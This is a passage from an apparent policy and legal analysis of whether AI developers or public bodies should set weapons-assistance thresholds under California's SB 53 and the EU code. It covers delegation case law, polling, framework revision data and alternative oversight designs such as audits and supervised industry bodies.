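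In Europe, a signatory's justification goes to the AI Office. This satisfies Schmidt's condition that transparency becomes accountability only when a specific forum scrutinises the information. But the public may see only a summary and has to trust the office to read the rest critically.

#### Punishment

Black identifies a problem of "many hands" when one body writes rules and another enforces them. The writer is hard to hold to account for poor enforcement, and the enforcer may be hard to hold to account for rules it did not write. After an attack, California's attorney general could say that he enforced the framework as written, the developer that it followed the law, and legislators that they left technical matters to those who understood them. Each claim would have some merit, and voters would struggle to know whom to remove from office.

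Punishment is useful because it makes a company more likely to keep its promises, which Buchanan and Keohane count in an institution's favour. But keeping promises does not by itself give a company the right to decide for others. Tenants could still question a landlord's right to decide that one exit was enough, even if he faithfully enforced his own fire rules.

#### The power to change the law

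Voters can replace the legislators who have the power to rewrite SB 53, but that on its own doesn't give public authority to the lines developers draw. A legislature could also regulate an industry it now leaves alone, and nobody concludes that every decision in that industry has public authority. The power to change a law adds more legitimacy when people know and care enough to use it.

The evidence on how much AI matters to voters is mixed. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that AI ranked last among 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) described AI as a key issue in the midterm elections, mainly because of data centres and fears about jobs. A voter angry about electricity prices may help elect a legislator who is tougher on AI,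 but the legislator can't learn from her vote how much weapons risk she would accept.

#### Expertise

Developers' expertise helps settle how capable a model is. It can't settle how much risk other people should bear.

Suppose a company's scientists know that releasing a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, an average of one death every ten years. The same model might speed up drug research enough to save many more lives. Someone still has to decide whether the trade is acceptable, and whether a small chance of mass killing should count for more than the average number of deaths. Two toxicologists who agree on every fact could disagree about this without either making a scientific mistake.

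Black reports a similar argument about ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names. The legal scholar Michael Froomkin accepted ICANN as legitimate for technical coordination but not for broader policy, because it made decisions in private with limited participation. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could be a legitimate body to measure uplift but not to decide how much uplift is too much.

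The best reply is that facts and values are hard to separate in practice. "Meaningful uplift" has no agreed unit, so a legislature might set a limit that nobody could apply. A company's provisional line could be better than none, and Buchanan and Keohane would count that in its favour as long as no feasible alternative was significantly better. This was a reasonable defence of SB 53 in 2025. It weakens as public bodies learn to test models, and it never addressed the developer's conflict of interest. German banks also knew their borrowers better than supervisors did, but underestimated risk where doing so saved them capital.

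The premises therefore show only that the legislature was entitled to make developers write frameworks and follow them, and that those duties have public authority. This does not establish the argument's conclusion, because a particular threshold does not acquire the same authority just by appearing in a framework.

### Does near-universal agreement make authorship unimportant?

It may not matter who writes a rule if nearly everyone agrees with it, and hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a terrorist make a chemical weapon. Almost every state has joined the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, and in 2004 the United Nations Security Council required all states to outlaw attempts by private groups to make those weapons or nuclear ones.

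Buchanan and Keohane's theory partly supports this. They use the example of driving on one side of the road. People need a common rule but have little reason to care which one, so the question of legitimacy doesn't arise. Refusing to give a self-declared attacker a complete weapons plan is similar in one respect, because almost any author would write the same rule.

But the agreement covers the weapons much better than it covers the knowledge behind them. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins only in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban therefore depends partly on purpose, which a chatbot usually cannot verify. A vaccine designer and an attacker could ask the same question about how a virus spreads. People who detect toxins, treat poisoning victims or destroy old chemical weapons also need information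 that could help someone cause harm.

Experts disagree about such cases even when they have plenty of time. In December 2011 an American biosecurity advisory board recommended that two scientific journals leave details out of papers on the transmission of bird flu. In March 2012, after the scientists had revised the papers, the board supported publishing both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. All 18 voters opposed biological weapons, but the six dissenters disagreed with the majority about where to draw the line.

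False refusals cause a different disagreement. Suppose a company receives 10 million biology questions a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. Its classifier blocks 99 percent of the dangerous questions and mistakenly blocks 1 percent of the others. It therefore stops 99 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one. People who all want the classifier to stop terrorists could still disagree about this ratio. A biosecurity official might find it acceptable, while a doctor in a small clinic, without the trusted access that a large laboratory can negotiate, might find it intolerable.

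So the argument from consensus works for the clearest requests, where it makes little practical difference who draws the line, but fails where developers have real discretion. They nearly always have it when setting a capability threshold, because the threshold depends on how much added risk justifies how much protection, and the treaties do not address that.

### Legal limits on private rule-making

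Courts in America and Europe have long limited how far public bodies may delegate their powers to private ones. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives fix hours and wages for everyone else. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given power over businesses to competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs, rather than to a disinterested official.

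But in 1940, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Supreme Court upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it allowed a private company to help run a telephone subsidy fund because the Federal Communications Commission kept control of the decisions.

A horse racing dispute shows how much the government's power to change private rules can matter. In 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against a law that let a private authority write national racing rules, because the Federal Trade Commission could check only whether the rules were consistent with the statute. Within weeks, Congress gave the commission the power to change the rules.

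SB 53 probably does not violate this doctrine. The Constitution's guarantee of due process places limits on states similar to those *Carter Coal* applied to Congress, but a developer's framework binds only the developer. Anthropic cannot use its threshold to restrict OpenAI, and a refusal puts no legal duty on the user. California's courts generally allow delegation if the legislature has made the fundamental policy decision and provided safeguards. A challenger could argue that setting the acceptable level of risk is the fundamental decision, but would still have to show that SB 53 delegated power over other people.

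Anyone who relies on the argument for legitimacy faces a dilemma. If a threshold is just a company's decision about its own product, the state has not unlawfully delegated power, but it has not given the company any public authority either. If the threshold does have public authority, the state should have the last word on it, as the commission did in the 1940 coal case. California's law avoids the constitutional problem largely because it gives developers little official power.

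The European doctrine comes from a 1958 case brought by Meroni, an Italian steelmaker. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers levies to even out the price of scrap, and Meroni challenged a demand for payment. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers under its supervision, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making policy. In 2014 the court applied the doctrine more flexibly, letting an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, restrict short selling under tightly defined conditions.

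The *Meroni* doctrine probably does not apply to the EU code either. A signatory's acceptance criteria do not bind other companies, and the Commission can still find that a developer violated the AI Act even if it met its criteria. That might change if the Commission treated a company's criteria as conclusive. If the AI Office accepted every framework without reading it carefully, a court might find no formal delegation, but companies would in practice be making the policy, which the *Meroni* judgment was meant to prevent.

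### Whom the public trusts

Opinion polls measure sociological legitimacy. They can show whether people would accept a developer's claim that it has the right to set a threshold, but not who actually has that right.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, a 2025 Gallup report by Vigers and Lall, found little support for letting each company write its own rules. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked about running advanced AI systems. Fathom (2025), an organisation that promotes new approaches to AI governance, asked about trust in different groups. Two of the most useful later polls are Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

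| Poll | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Nationally representative US adults, 2025 | Who should create rules for companies developing AI? (More than one answer possible) | Government 54%, companies together 53%, each company for itself 16% |
| Sargent and colleagues | 2,000 US adults, March–April 2025 | As AI becomes more capable, "who would you trust most to manage and operate" it? | "None of the above" was the most common answer, and partnerships were the most popular real option |
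| Fathom | 2,036 interviews, August–September 2025 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal government 35% |
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows AI development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |

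The questions are paraphrased except where quotation marks appear, and the wording matters a lot. Fathom's respondents trusted technology companies more than the federal government, while Verasight's preferred the government to the companies by three to one. These results are compatible because someone can doubt that officials are competent and still think that they, not a company, should make the final decision. Verasight's question is a closer measure of legitimacy because it is about who should decide.

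Trust in the government is fragile, too. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports on a May 2026 survey of 2,064 adults. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. This difference may depend on which party holds the White House. Moving the decision from companies to a federal agency would not automatically win public confidence.

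In the Gallup survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48 percent for the government and 37 percent for each company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above technology companies. SB 53 does not guarantee independent experts a decisive role.

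Suspicion of the companies seems to extend to the rules they propose. Verasight found that 43 percent of adults thought the industry's proposed regulations were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought the main aim was to protect the public. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That poll ended two days before President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police themselves through voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, so it did not measure reactions to the agreement.

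Verasight asked survey respondents whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model's safety. Fifty-six percent said they did not know enough about the dispute, 30 percent chose the government, and 14 percent chose Anthropic.

None of these polls described the arrangement in SB 53. The closest figure is Gallup's 16 percent support for company-made rules. Support might rise if the question mentioned fines, or fall if it mentioned that the company can change the threshold without permission. A pollster could test both versions and also ask who should decide how much weapons risk is acceptable.

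## Whether the law only ratifies what developers had already decided

Few Americans want each AI company to write its own rules, but the leading companies had written theirs before any of the AI laws existed. Critics say the laws merely "ratify" the limits developers had already set. They mean that if the laws left those rules unchanged, legislators attached penalties to private decisions without making the decisions any more public.

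### Two meanings of ratification

For Braithwaite, ratification meant approval by an agency that could refuse it. He suggested that a legislature could order the agency not to accept the existing "state of the art" in mine safety, because American coal miners were three times as likely as British ones to be killed at work. Ratification could then force a whole industry to improve its practices. The chapter on enforced self-regulation in Ayres and Braithwaite's book is a revised and expanded version of Braithwaite's 1982 article.

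Critics of the AI laws mean the weaker kind of ratification, in which the state enforces a limit it had no power to reject. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards once 40 percent of novices succeed at a test task with the model's help. An agency with the power of approval could insist on 20 percent instead. A state that only ratifies can't act until the company breaks its own rule, for example by releasing a model without the safeguards after 41 percent of novices succeeded with its help.

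An agency could approve different thresholds for different companies. Braithwaite cited work by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser on uniform standards. As a uniform standard gets stricter, a few more firms decide that breaking it is cheaper than meeting it, so at some point overall performance gets worse. An agency that reviews each company's rules separately can avoid this by demanding more from the companies that can comply cheaply.

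### How company practice becomes the meaning of a law

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied how companies' own practices can acquire legal force without legislation. American civil rights laws banned discrimination at work but did not explicitly require employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Employers who wanted to show that they were complying created equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and formal discipline policies. As these spread, lawyers and judges came to see them as what a law-abiding employer does. Some judges then took the existence of a procedure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether it worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organisations it regulates.

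Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They counted a judge as deferring only if the judge inferred fair treatment from a policy or procedure without really examining whether it was adequate. District court judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, deference rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s.

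Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, estimated that an employee with an otherwise even chance of winning at least part of a case would have about a 25 percent chance if the judge deferred to one of the employer's policies without examining it, and about a 23 percent chance if the judge examined the policy and found it adequate. An unexamined policy therefore helped an employer almost as much as one a judge had found adequate. The effect of deference persisted when they compared opinions by the same judge, so it does not simply reflect some judges' sympathy for employers. But they did not measure whether the judges were right, and a judge may not examine a policy because the case is weak for other reasons.

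A 1986 case shows a court really scrutinizing a company's use of its own policy. Mississippi Power & Light defended its refusal to promote a woman by citing its policy against nepotism, since her husband also worked there. She won after the court found that the company had often not applied the policy to men whose wives worked there, and had not mentioned it to her until after she complained. The promotion would not even have broken the policy's exact terms.

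A court could defer to a developer's safety framework or scrutinize it. Suppose the victims of a chemical attack sue a developer for negligence, and the developer points to its published framework. A deferential judge would take the framework as a sign of care. A more searching judge would ask whether the company had applied the same threshold to its other models, whether it had decided what the threshold meant before seeing the test results, and whether the threshold covered the weapon the attacker used. Edelman and her colleagues found that deference was most likely when judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. Uplift is also hard for a judge to observe, so the risk of deference seems high.

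*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of people who work on AI ethics inside companies, concludes that AI policy is already subject to legal endogeneity. It draws on the legal scholar Ari Waldman's account of privacy law, in which vague statutes and rules about process let companies' lawyers and compliance staff define what the law meant. The study also found that ethics staff sometimes had enough power to change products, so practices that companies invent are not always empty.

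The civil rights laws banned an outcome, and Edelman saw courts gradually let company procedures stand in for that ban over decades. SB 53 never banned the release of a dangerous model, and California's legislature relied on company frameworks from the start. The EU's AI Act is closer to the pattern Edelman described, because it requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever their frameworks contain. The danger in Europe is that officials will gradually come to accept a complete and well-written framework as proof that the risk is acceptable.

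### Who wrote the line?

To judge whether a law does more than ratify what developers had already decided, it helps to ask who wrote the definition of prohibited assistance, whether a public body can reject it, whether outsiders can contest it, and whether it would be different without the law.

In California, legislators wrote the definition of the harm. SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 until early September 2025. At a hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told Senator Scott Wiener that 100 "seems like a lot", according to San Francisco Public Press. The final bill sets it at 50. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director explained. The choice was casual, but any casualty threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and elected officials at least chose this one in public.

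The legislature left the capability threshold to developers and openly followed the industry. According to AGORA's copy of the act, it found that the major developers had already voluntarily established frameworks "as an industry best practice". It identified inconsistent or insufficient reporting by some developers as a problem, but did not find that anyone's threshold was too lax. The act also requires each developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

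### The lobbying over SB 53

San Francisco Public Press judged that SB 53 was strongest in July 2025. The Assembly's appropriations committee weakened it on 29 August, and legislators made dozens more changes by 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote. Wiener's office said the changes came out of discussions involving the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical assistance, and Wiener held talks with TechNet, a trade group. When reporters asked who was responsible for particular edits, his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions".

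The Assembly committee's analysis is more direct about the purpose, listing more than a dozen ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping audits and cutting the maximum penalty, they raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also added the exemption for information that is publicly available in substantially similar form. This exemption matters most for weapons because it narrows the public definition of the harm. There is a reasonable argument for it, since a chatbot that repeats a library book adds little danger, but legislators added it while trying to satisfy the bill's opponents.

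Companies also had political money behind them. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that two new political spending groups had launched before the September amendments. Meta set up one, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

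The industry didn't simply write the law, though. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic was the only leading developer to support it publicly before it passed. Trade groups whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta still opposed it after the amendments, as Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reported. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The act instead lets the Office of Emergency Services accept only federal rules, and only in place of the state's incident reporting. The bill still passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

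The lobbying mostly weakened the checks on the limits developers set for themselves. SB 53 already relied on protocols that developers wrote. Some critics blame lobbyists for the lack of a publicly set threshold, but it is better explained by the earlier veto of SB 1047 and the working group's advice to draw on industry expertise.

New York's experience suggests that the pressure was not limited to California. When Newsom signed SB 53, San Francisco Public Press wrote that New York's bill might have withstood the lobbying better, because it kept fines of up to $30 million and let officials read most redacted text. Within three months, New York's legislators had agreed to rewrite the bill along the lines of California's law.

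### The drafting of the EU code

The European Commission appointed experts independent of the companies, with backgrounds in industry, academia and policy, to lead the drafting of the safety chapter, which took nine months. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs describe several rounds of drafting that incorporated feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. They acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" but do not say which groups won which arguments, so it is hard to judge how far companies shaped the text.

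The code is more demanding than SB 53 because it requires developers to set measurable tiers and add a safety margin. But each developer still chooses its own tiers. The code also counts a practice as best practice if developers accept it among themselves. The chairs assumed when writing the chapter that it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. Fewer than ten companies could therefore settle what counts as best practice, and they would all benefit from a standard they already meet.

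Neither law passes the test of authorship. In California the public defined the harm and wrote a list of topics, while in Europe it also wrote detailed instructions for the developer's document.

### Can a public body reject it?

California's SB 53 fails here because it gives no official the power to reject a developer's framework. SB 1047 would at least have given the attorney general access to the unredacted plans.

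EU law does somewhat more than ratify what developers had already decided, because the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model after its release. A developer that expected the Commission to use this power could change which weapons assistance it prohibits.

Using the power of rejection would take staff. In their statement of July 2025, the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to grow to 200. They called the existing staff exceptional but too few, and said urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier. A small team facing a long technical justification may find it easier to check that every required heading is there than to argue that a tier is in the wrong place. If that became a habit, Europe would in practice ratify what developers had decided, despite its power to reject it.

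### Can outsiders contest it?

SB 53 gives outsiders no formal way to challenge a threshold. The EU code is slightly better, because it requires a framework to describe whether, and by what process, input from outside bodies, including governments, affects the decision to release a model. As with the Seoul commitments, a company can comply by stating that it takes no such input.

The code's rules on outside testing give critics more information. After releasing a model, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one the developer has already assessed. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

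The European code meets this test for measurements but not for thresholds. Suppose a developer reports that its model is still below its second weapons tier. A university team tests the version without safeguards, finds that it is well above that tier, and publishes the result about six weeks after telling the company. The developer would have to respond to the evidence that its measurement was wrong. But if the team agreed with the measurement and thought the tier was set too high, the code would give it no procedure for challenging it.

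Giving outsiders more rights would cause delays. Braithwaite cited figures from 1973, when the Atomic Energy Commission took an average of 6 months to approve a nuclear plant's construction permit if only the applicant took part. When an outside party had full standing to intervene, the average delay was 29 months. AI developers release new models every few months, so a delay that long would last through several generations of models. This is a good reason to let outsiders contest a threshold when a company sets or changes it, instead of at every release.

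### Frameworks before and after the laws

Nobody can observe what developers would have done without the laws, so the nearest substitute is to compare their frameworks before and after 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

The law does not appear to have led any company to publish its first framework. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still counted twelve in September 2026. San Francisco Public Press identified five companies that SB 53 would cover (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and all five had already published a framework. The laws did lead companies that already had frameworks to produce extra documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework and OpenAI's governance framework.

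Zhu collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added it, and whether a reader could have learned of the change from the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. The table adds up Zhu's counts for the six revisions before the date and the six after it.

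| | Six revisions before 1 January 2026 | Six revisions after |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments added | 52 | 121, including 57 by Meta |
| Commitments strengthened | 32 | 45 |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 113 | 117 |
| Changes that the company's account did not fully identify | 60% | 67% |

The last row leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

Companies added more than twice as many commitments after the law took effect as before, which is the best sign that it made a difference. But Meta added almost half of them, and without Meta the increase is only from 52 to 64. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell slightly, from 78 to 72 percent. Google DeepMind strengthened ten commitments and weakened six in its 2026 revision, while xAI strengthened ten and weakened 24.

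Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. Developers knew in 2025 that the laws were coming and may have adapted early, and the EU code was already available that August. Competition and more capable models also gave developers reasons to rewrite their frameworks. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently. Agreement between the different coders was strong on whether a commitment had changed, but weaker on whether the company had announced the change.

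The count of weakened commitments may also slightly exaggerate the retreat, because it includes commitments that a company moved to another document. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits into a compliance document. Zhu counts this among the weakenings, but moving a commitment from a policy Anthropic can abandon to a framework the state can enforce arguably strengthens it. Such moves were rare, and leaving them out does not change the overall share.

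Weapons thresholds changed, but there is no sign that the laws made them stricter. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its higher threshold to require less damage but more help, so it is unclear whether the threshold became stricter overall. It revised the chemical and biological threshold in its compliance framework on 8 June, according to the changelog Zhu examined. Anthropic has withdrawn earlier versions of the framework, so outsiders can read its description of the changes but cannot check it. OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 correspond to the High and Critical levels it was already using, which looks very much like ratification.

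Some thresholds also became less exact. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research once gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The 2025 revision dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. This was not a weapons threshold, and the change came before SB 53 took effect, but nothing in SB 53 would prevent a developer from making a weapons threshold less exact in the same way.

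| Test | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Did the public write the line? | Fails | Fails, but the public wrote detailed requirements for the document |
| Can a public body reject it? | Fails | Passes in part, after a model's release |
| Can outsiders contest it? | Fails | Passes for measurements, fails for thresholds |
| Would it be different without the law? | Passes for publication, no evidence that it passes for weapons thresholds | Probably passes for the form of the document, no evidence that it passes for weapons thresholds |

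### Is it wrong to ratify good practice?

Turning good practice into law is an ordinary way to legislate, and it has advantages: the practice already works somewhere, the best companies will not fight it, and the others have to catch up. Senator Scott Wiener's office defended SB 53 this way, saying it would level the playing field between developers.

But lawmakers and courts usually keep the power to decide whether an industry's practice is good enough. In 1932 a US appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Most tugboats didn't carry reliable radios then, but the court held the owners liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The court treated industry practice as evidence of what was reasonable but made the final decision itself.

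SB 53 turned only part of the industry's practice into law. It requires developers to have a framework and follow it, but lets each developer choose the threshold inside it. A food code written this way would make each restaurant post a refrigerator temperature of its own choosing and fine it if the refrigerator got warmer than that. A legislature that wanted to copy the best restaurants would normally require the temperature they use. Under the SB 53 approach, every restaurant has a posted temperature, including those that never had one, but customers may be no safer. The defence therefore justifies the duty to have a framework much better than it justifies the threshold.

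### A floor against silence

SB 53 also requires a large developer in California to keep a framework in force, review it every year and publish a justification for any material change. Before 2026, a company under commercial pressure could have deleted its policy and refused to discuss it. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause shows that even a careful company may retreat. A comparison of published frameworks cannot detect the withdrawals that the law prevents.

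This is probably the best reply to the charge of ratification, but the legal minimum is lower than it looks. A company can publish a justification that explains why it rewrote its framework without listing what it changed. Anthropic explained its February revision of the voluntary policy at length, yet its account did not fully identify 58 of the 86 changes that Zhu counted. For 27 of them, a reader would not even have learned that commitments of that general kind had changed. Across all the companies, accounts missed 70 percent of weakened commitments and 52 percent of strengthened ones. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in the new parts.

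The EU code requires a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, but a company could meet this requirement with a general description. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic comes close to this when it publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit. It has done so for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

xAI's revision of June 2026 is a harder case for the floor. Zhu found no account of it at all, though the study counted 44 material changes to individual commitments. If that document is xAI's framework under SB 53 and the changes were material to the framework as a whole, the company had to publish a justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not define a material modification, so the attorney general would have to persuade a court on that point before he could enforce even this modest duty.

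### Can the "state of the art" outrun the companies?

Europe can answer the charge that its rules only ratify developers' decisions in a way that California cannot, because the "state of the art" that signatories' frameworks must match includes the forefront of research, not only what companies already do. A university or government laboratory could therefore raise the standard without any company's agreement. If researchers invented a better way to draw out a model's hidden abilities, the AI Office could tell developers that their old tests were no longer good enough, even if every developer still used them.

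There is plenty of room for such pressure, because the typical framework falls far short of the best practices that Stelling and colleagues found across the industry. If the AI Office treated all of those practices as the minimum for a state-of-the-art framework, most signatories would have to change their frameworks substantially. This resembles Braithwaite's suggestion that a legislature could forbid an agency to accept an industry's current standards, except that European officials would have to argue for higher standards after the company had already adopted its framework.

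The duty is likely to improve testing and safeguards more than it changes thresholds. How much risk a company would tolerate matters most in drawing the line, but no company defines this well, so there is little good practice to copy. Research can't easily fill that gap. If a new method showed that a developer had underestimated a risk, the code would give the AI Office strong grounds to insist on that method. But the code lets the developer decide in its framework how much risk is acceptable, unless the Commission challenges that decision under the AI Act.

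## Designs that give public bodies a larger part in drawing the line

Lawmakers could give public officials more control over weapons thresholds while leaving part of the task to developers. The smallest change would add an outside audit requirement to the existing laws. At the other extreme, a legislature could itself prohibit certain kinds of help, as Congress did in 1999 for certain weapons instruction given by people.

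### Mandatory outside audits

Illinois will require audits that check only whether a company followed its own framework. A stronger law would also require auditors to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The first version of Congress's FRONTIER Act bill included both kinds of audit. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would have undergone a yearly compliance audit, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The very largest would also have had to hire an "independent verification organization", a federally licensed private firm. This firm would have judged whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defined as a level outweighed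 by the model's anticipated benefits.

That definition is a loose public standard, because two verifiers who agreed on the facts could still weigh the benefits and the risk differently. The developer would still write the threshold, and the verifier would be required to refer a model to the Commerce Secretary only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Much of the judgment about acceptable risk would therefore pass from one private company to another. The public body would need fewer weapons specialists than a regulator that tests models itself, but it would still need enough of them to tell a good verifier from a bad one.

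A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Illinois bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. The July bill relied on licensing and a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Having the regulator pick the auditor and bill the developer would be a simpler remedy.

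Audits may become common before any such law passes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic would give private firms a much larger job than auditing. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to turn laws into working requirements for AI, and that industry bodies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk is worth accepting. Their proposal, first released in 2019 and set out in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), is for governments to set the outcomes and private regulators to work out how to achieve them.

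For weapons assistance, a government might require that a model answer fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the dangerous requests in a secret test. Private regulators would compete to supply the detailed rules, monitoring and penalties, and each developer would have to buy these services from one of them. The government would audit the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any whose clients missed the target, but it would not normally review a developer's framework.

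Competition is meant to produce better oversight methods, including automated ones. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a private bank regulator that builds software to sample a bank's transactions continuously. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, which would suit models released worldwide.

The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark would address this by licensing private regulators, so that one that lets its clients miss the public target loses its business. This works well for bank fraud, which happens every day, so the government can count it. Weapons attacks are too rare for a count to show how well a regulator is doing, so officials would have to rely on tests of the models instead. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that the government would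 then have to develop and run its own tests, duplicating the work it had hoped to hand over.

The small number of developers makes this worse. If five developers shared two private regulators, each regulator would have two or three clients, and losing one could ruin it. Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and weapons assistance looks like one of the harder cases.

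California's SB 813 has some of the same features. As Thomas described the bill in April 2026, a state commission would license verifiers, and developers that used one could gain some protection from liability. Participation would be voluntary, so a developer that expected an unfavorable assessment could choose not to take part.

### An industry body under government supervision

Thomas would have the developers write one set of rules together, with an agency holding final authority over them. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the successor to the brokers' association whose inspections Braithwaite cited in 1982. Every American brokerage must belong to FINRA, which writes rules for its members, inspects them and can expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them.

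Under the proposal, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, which most leading developers have already joined. Each company would have a seat on the forum's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Company fees would pay staff market wages, so the forum could hire people a government department could not afford. The agency would need fewer experts, but they would have to understand the forum's rules well enough to reject a bad one.

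In Thomas's example from biology, a developer's new model scores above the forum's limit on a test of biological risk, so the developer must complete further safety tests before releasing it. If the results are inadequate, the forum can require more safeguards or block the release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the forum can suspend it and impose a fine, and the agency could go to court if the forum did nothing.

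A common limit would remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. It would also let developers agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law. Because the agency could change or reject the rules, the scheme would resemble the coal law that the Supreme Court upheld in 1940.

But competitors who write a limit together may all prefer a lax one. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas concedes that this concentrates power, and would counter it with independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. Thomas adds, correctly, that the public can watch a dozen companies more closely than 3,000, but this helps only if the agency then acts. At the least, the independent directors should outnumber the companies' representatives, as the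 Securities and Exchange Commission requires at FINRA.

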